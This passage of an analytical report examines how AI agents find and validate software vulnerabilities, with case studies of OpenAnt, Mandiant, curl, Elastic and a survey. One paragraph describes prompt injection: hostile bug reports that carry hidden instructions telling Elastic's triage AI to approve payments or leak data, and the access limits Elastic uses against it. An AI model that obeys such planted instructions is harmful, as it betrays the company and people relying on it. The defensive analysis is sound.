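The 46 findings that OpenAnt failed to reproduce show why a team should record the reason for each failure. In 24 cases the test was inconclusive, in eight it ended in an error, and in one something blocked it. Only 13 tests ran and failed to show the vulnerability.

The 144 successes are weaker evidence than they look, because one model writes the attack, the environment it runs in and the script that reports the result. Chen's audit found that success messages from a pipeline with a similar arrangement were almost worthless. Korda and Evron don't describe a negative control or a run on patched software, and their system deletes each test afterwards, so nobody can inspect it. They also don't report how many of these successes the projects' maintainers accepted.

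The stage before reproduction may have removed real vulnerabilities. In that stage, Korda and Evron tell the model to imagine an attacker who has only a web browser. That suits web applications such as Flowise, where 85 of 129 flagged findings survived. In the encryption library OpenSSL, only three of 28 did. Some of the other 25 were probably false, but attackers can target OpenSSL with network messages that no browser would produce, such as the malformed message that triggers the OpenSSL flaw Chen examined.

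Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes a harness at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The harness reported tens of thousands of findings from tens of millions of lines of code in its first ten months. During an investigation into stolen company code, it helped find more than 100 verified, severe flaws in two days. Its findings in public software have led to 12 CVE numbers, and another dozen are going through disclosure.

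Several AI agents assess each suspected vulnerability that the harness flags, and another agent combines their assessments into a verdict. Mandiant's consultants then try to reproduce every confirmed finding and discard those they can't. A "verified" finding here has therefore been reproduced by a person, which is stronger evidence than confirmation by an AI checker alone. Help Net Security doesn't report what share of the agents' confirmed findings the consultants discarded, which would be the most useful number for judging the agents.

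Unlike most teams, Mandiant can measure recall. According to SecurityBrief, Mandiant builds artificial codebases with planted flaws, has human experts verify them, and compares the harness's findings with the known answers. Because the code is private, a model can't have memorised it, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Neither account gives the scores.

### What arrived at curl

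The records above come from people who send findings. Daniel Stenberg of curl has written about receiving them for well over a year, so we can see how the reports to one project changed.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| One week in April 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | About 15–16% |
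| One AI scan, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) |

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions to curl's bug bounty were "AI slop", and said the share of valid reports had fallen well below that of earlier years. The bounty had worked well until then, paying over $90,000 for reports of 81 genuine security problems since 2019. The project ended it in January 2026.

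By spring the reports had improved, but there were many more of them. In his April 11, 2026 weekly note, Stenberg called their quality high but said that many described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. According to daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*, 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said that curl now received more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. By October, Stenberg considered the slop practically gone, and almost every report involved AI. Many came with good reproducers, which used to be hard for reporters to make.

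The November scan shows that a working reproducer doesn't prove a finding is a vulnerability. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which searches open-source projects whose maintainers ask for it, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be "just bugs". Three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

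Of the findings, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg says that AI tools often combine curl's options in ways that no real application would. Running the reproducer triggers the unexpected behaviour, but it harms nobody in practice. A reproduction agent that repeated these 41 tests would have confirmed nearly all of them.

The curl team has also recently raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability, partly to cope with the volume of reports, so it might have accepted more of the 45 a year earlier. Comparing confirmation rates over time is therefore risky even within one project. A scanner with a low confirmation rate can still find serious flaws. An Anthropic employee had earlier used the same scanner to find a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the victim's machine. Stenberg calls it one of curl's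 worst vulnerabilities in a long time.

Other recipients have changed their rules. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop* reports that the code-hosting company GitHub has tightened its definition of a complete bug report. GitHub still welcomes AI-assisted findings, but wants the sender to verify and reproduce them and include a working PoC. Many submissions had lacked one, relied on unrealistic attacks, or repeated issues that GitHub already listed as ineligible. The new rule makes the sender do the second check. It should reduce the number of reports without a PoC, but senders can still submit a PoC for an unrealistic attack.

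### Elastic's triage system

The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through its bug bounty in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes the AI system the company built to sort them. One agent assesses each report, and a second agent assesses it independently before seeing the first agent's analysis. If a report seems worth testing, the system tries the described attack on a temporary machine.

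Elastic's second agent found mistakes in roughly 15% of cases, such as severity scores that followed the reporter's claim too closely. In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of the system adopted the reporter's language without checking it. This supports leaving severity labels and persuasive arguments out of a handover. But Elastic doesn't compare the system's accuracy with and without the second agent.

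Elastic's system agreed with human engineers on 85% of 764 old reports whose outcomes were known. Elastic doesn't say whether those reports were held out from tuning, and they probably weren't. It tuned the system's rules on what it calls its entire history of 3,317 reports, and gave the model examples from that history. Unless the 764 reports arrived later, they helped shape the rules. The system may still judge new reports well, but 85% probably overstates its accuracy on them.

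Elastic tuned its system on a sample of 300 reports, studying every mistake and adding rules to prevent it. After five rounds, accuracy on the sample had risen from 75% to 84%, and precision from 52% to 68%. These gains were misleading, because when Elastic ran the system on its full history, it found failures in whole categories that the sample had underrepresented. For example, the system rejected cross-site scripting reports too readily.

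Agreement of 85% may also be less impressive than it sounds, because most reports to the programme are invalid. Elastic doesn't say what share of the 764 reports the engineers accepted, but if it was 20%, a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them 80% of the time. The precision figure is more informative. Even after tuning, engineers had rejected about a third of the reports in the sample that the system would have accepted.

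Elastic's system reproduces about half of the reports it attempts. It often fails because the reporter tested an old version, or because the behaviour is normal for the reporter's settings. Elastic agrees that accuracy on new reports is the number that matters, and says it will publish that figure once it has enough of them.

### How well autonomous validation is documented

For *SoK* (November 2026), Lbath, Suri and colleagues collected more than 50,000 sources on AI vulnerability research and graded the strongest results. They conclude that AI agents can now discover and validate vulnerabilities without human help, and that the results hold up about nine times in ten, as often as an expert's. The survey gives extra weight to results that an independent party has confirmed.

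| System | Findings that held up | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90.6% of 1,752 assessed | Independent firms |
| Aikido Attack, a commercial agent | 96% | A security firm |
| XBOW, June 2025 | 72% of 886 closed reports | The bounty programmes that received them |

The programmes' judgements are much better evidence than a company's own survival rate. The XBOW figure also qualifies the "zero false positives" of Dolan-Gavitt's talk, because the programmes did not judge 28% of the reports to be genuine, even though XBOW's staff had reviewed them before sending them.

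However, these results are weak evidence of how well the validation step works on its own. Lbath and colleagues measure correctness as precision, because people can check the findings a system delivers but don't know which vulnerabilities it missed. A validator could therefore discard half of all real vulnerabilities and still get the top grade. Their survey also uses the same reports about Mythos Preview to grade both discovery and validation. If 90.6% of the final findings are real, the discovery agent may have been very accurate, or the validator may have removed many errors.

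Results also vary with the target. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of findings confirmed ranged from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at the encryption library wolfSSL. Baxevanis says almost nothing survives when the Ethereum Foundation's agents search mature, heavily audited code, and declines to publish acceptance rates because they would reflect the target more than the method. That is a fair reason, but without the rates, outsiders can't check how well the method works.

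Some teams report the number of fixes instead, which can understate how many findings are real, because an unfixed report isn't necessarily false. Eleven of the problems that curl's maintainers accepted from the November scan were still waiting to be fixed when Stenberg wrote about them. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers had fixed 25% of the 1,871 findings that Anthropic sent after a security firm had reviewed them, and 5% of the 3,216 that it sent directly. Human review may have made the first group more convincing, but the groups could also differ in age, severity and target.

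### What the records have in common

Nearly every team changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of any improvement in the findings came from isolation. Cloudflare added a second model, a required threat model and a PoC rule, and improved the context it gives its agents. Elastic added a second reviewer along with dozens of rules about its own products. As with the experiments, no team compares its checker with an otherwise identical one that could read the first agent's reasoning.

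Recall is unknown for almost all of these systems. Cloudflare says it does not claim a false-negative rate, because nobody has a list of every bug in its code. A single run of its early system found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and later runs still find new ones. These results describe the hunters and don't show how many real vulnerabilities the validator rejected.

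Estimating the share of the validator's rejections that were real vulnerabilities would take fairly little work. If an engineer reviewed 300 rejections chosen at random and found no real vulnerabilities, we could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all rejections were real vulnerabilities. At half an hour each, the review would take 150 hours. None of these teams reports having done such a review.

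In many of the counts, "confirmed" also means only that the pipeline's own checker accepted the finding, yet the number of confirmed findings is used as evidence that the pipeline works. If the checker shares the finder's mistakes, it accepts false findings and the number goes up. The counts from curl, the bounty programmes and the independent firms avoid this problem because someone outside the pipeline judged the findings.

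Most of the companies have something to sell. Anthropic's guide teaches customers to use Anthropic's models, and Elastic built its triage system partly to try out its own workflow product. Companies also have little reason to write about a second agent that made no difference. The figures may still be accurate, and some of these companies also published unflattering ones. But favourable rates reported without counts, such as pwnkit's 30% to 60%, deserve the least weight.

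### What the second check costs

The computing cost is low. Elastic pays between $0.50 and $1.15 to analyse a report and between $0.80 and $4.90 to try to reproduce one. A typical report costs about $2 in total, so running all 1,390 reports through the system would have cost less than $3,000. An engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, so handling them all by hand would have taken about 700 to 1,400 hours.

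OpenAnt's search cost $1,461.25, or about $10 for each reproduced finding, and most of that was spent on deciding which code an attacker could reach. Korda and Evron spent $229 on Flowise and reproduced 64 findings, but spent $443 on OpenSSL and reproduced only one. Cloudflare's system uses almost all its computing budget to hunt for vulnerabilities. According to pwnkit, checking five findings takes the agent 15 to 20 extra turns.

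Suppose a check costs $5 per finding and an engineer's time costs $100 an hour. Checking all 116 findings in the invented example would cost $580. A checker whose errors are independent would remove about 90 of them and save 45 hours of reading, worth $4,500. It would also reject about two of the 18 real vulnerabilities. For a team that would otherwise have read the whole list, missing those two vulnerabilities matters much more than the $580.

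pwnkit accepts this trade openly, preferring to miss a real finding than to confirm a false one. The preference makes sense for a tool that reports to busy strangers. It makes less sense for a company that searches its own payment system and can afford to read a longer list.

Setting up the check takes more work than running it. Cloudflare's agents have made 25,472 requests for missing tools, machines and settings, and people had to fulfill many of them. Elastic had to build six versions of its test environment and write down years of its engineers' knowledge. Neither company's published costs include this work.

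### Why a person makes the final decision

These teams mostly leave the last step to people. Mandiant's consultants reproduce each finding, and an Elastic engineer decides what to do with every report. Cloudflare's system can write a fix, but a person must review it before it goes into the product. At the Ethereum Foundation, according to Baxevanis, a person decides which findings are real, which duplicate a known issue, and which to disclose.

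The strongest reason for keeping the reproduction agent separate is that a finding can be reproduced and still be wrong about whether the bug is a vulnerability. At curl, 36 of 45 findings described real bugs that the maintainers didn't consider vulnerabilities. Running the same tests again wouldn't have changed that, because somebody had to know how people use curl and decide what the project would treat as a security problem.

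Another reason is that anyone can send Elastic a report, so a hostile sender could include hidden instructions that tell the AI to approve a payment or leak information. Elastic's agents can't contact anyone outside the company and don't have the password for the bounty platform, so a manipulated agent can still write a misleading internal comment but can't act on it.

Elastic argues that because a person reviews every report, the system's accuracy affects efficiency and not safety. That holds only if the person would notice a wrong recommendation. An engineer who reads a detailed argument for rejecting a report may simply agree with it, as a second agent might agree with the first. Elastic says that human analysts are swayed by how a report presents its claims. To guard against this, the engineer could look at the claim and the test results before reading the AI's verdict. Elastic could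 also add some old, genuine reports to the rejected ones to see whether its engineers accept them.

There may also be too few people to review every finding. At half an hour each, Cloudflare's 7,245 findings would take about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of one engineer's working time. Anthropic says that engineers who receive a list of mostly non-exploitable findings stop trusting the reports and give up. A good second check protects human review by leaving people with few enough findings to read properly.

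The curl project has tried to share the decisions among more people. Since October 26, 2026, reporters have had to post low- or medium-severity vulnerabilities in the project's public issue tracker, where anyone can comment. More than 90% of recent submissions fall below high severity. Stenberg accepts that attackers will see these flaws before users have a fix, but says the maintainers could not keep up any other way.
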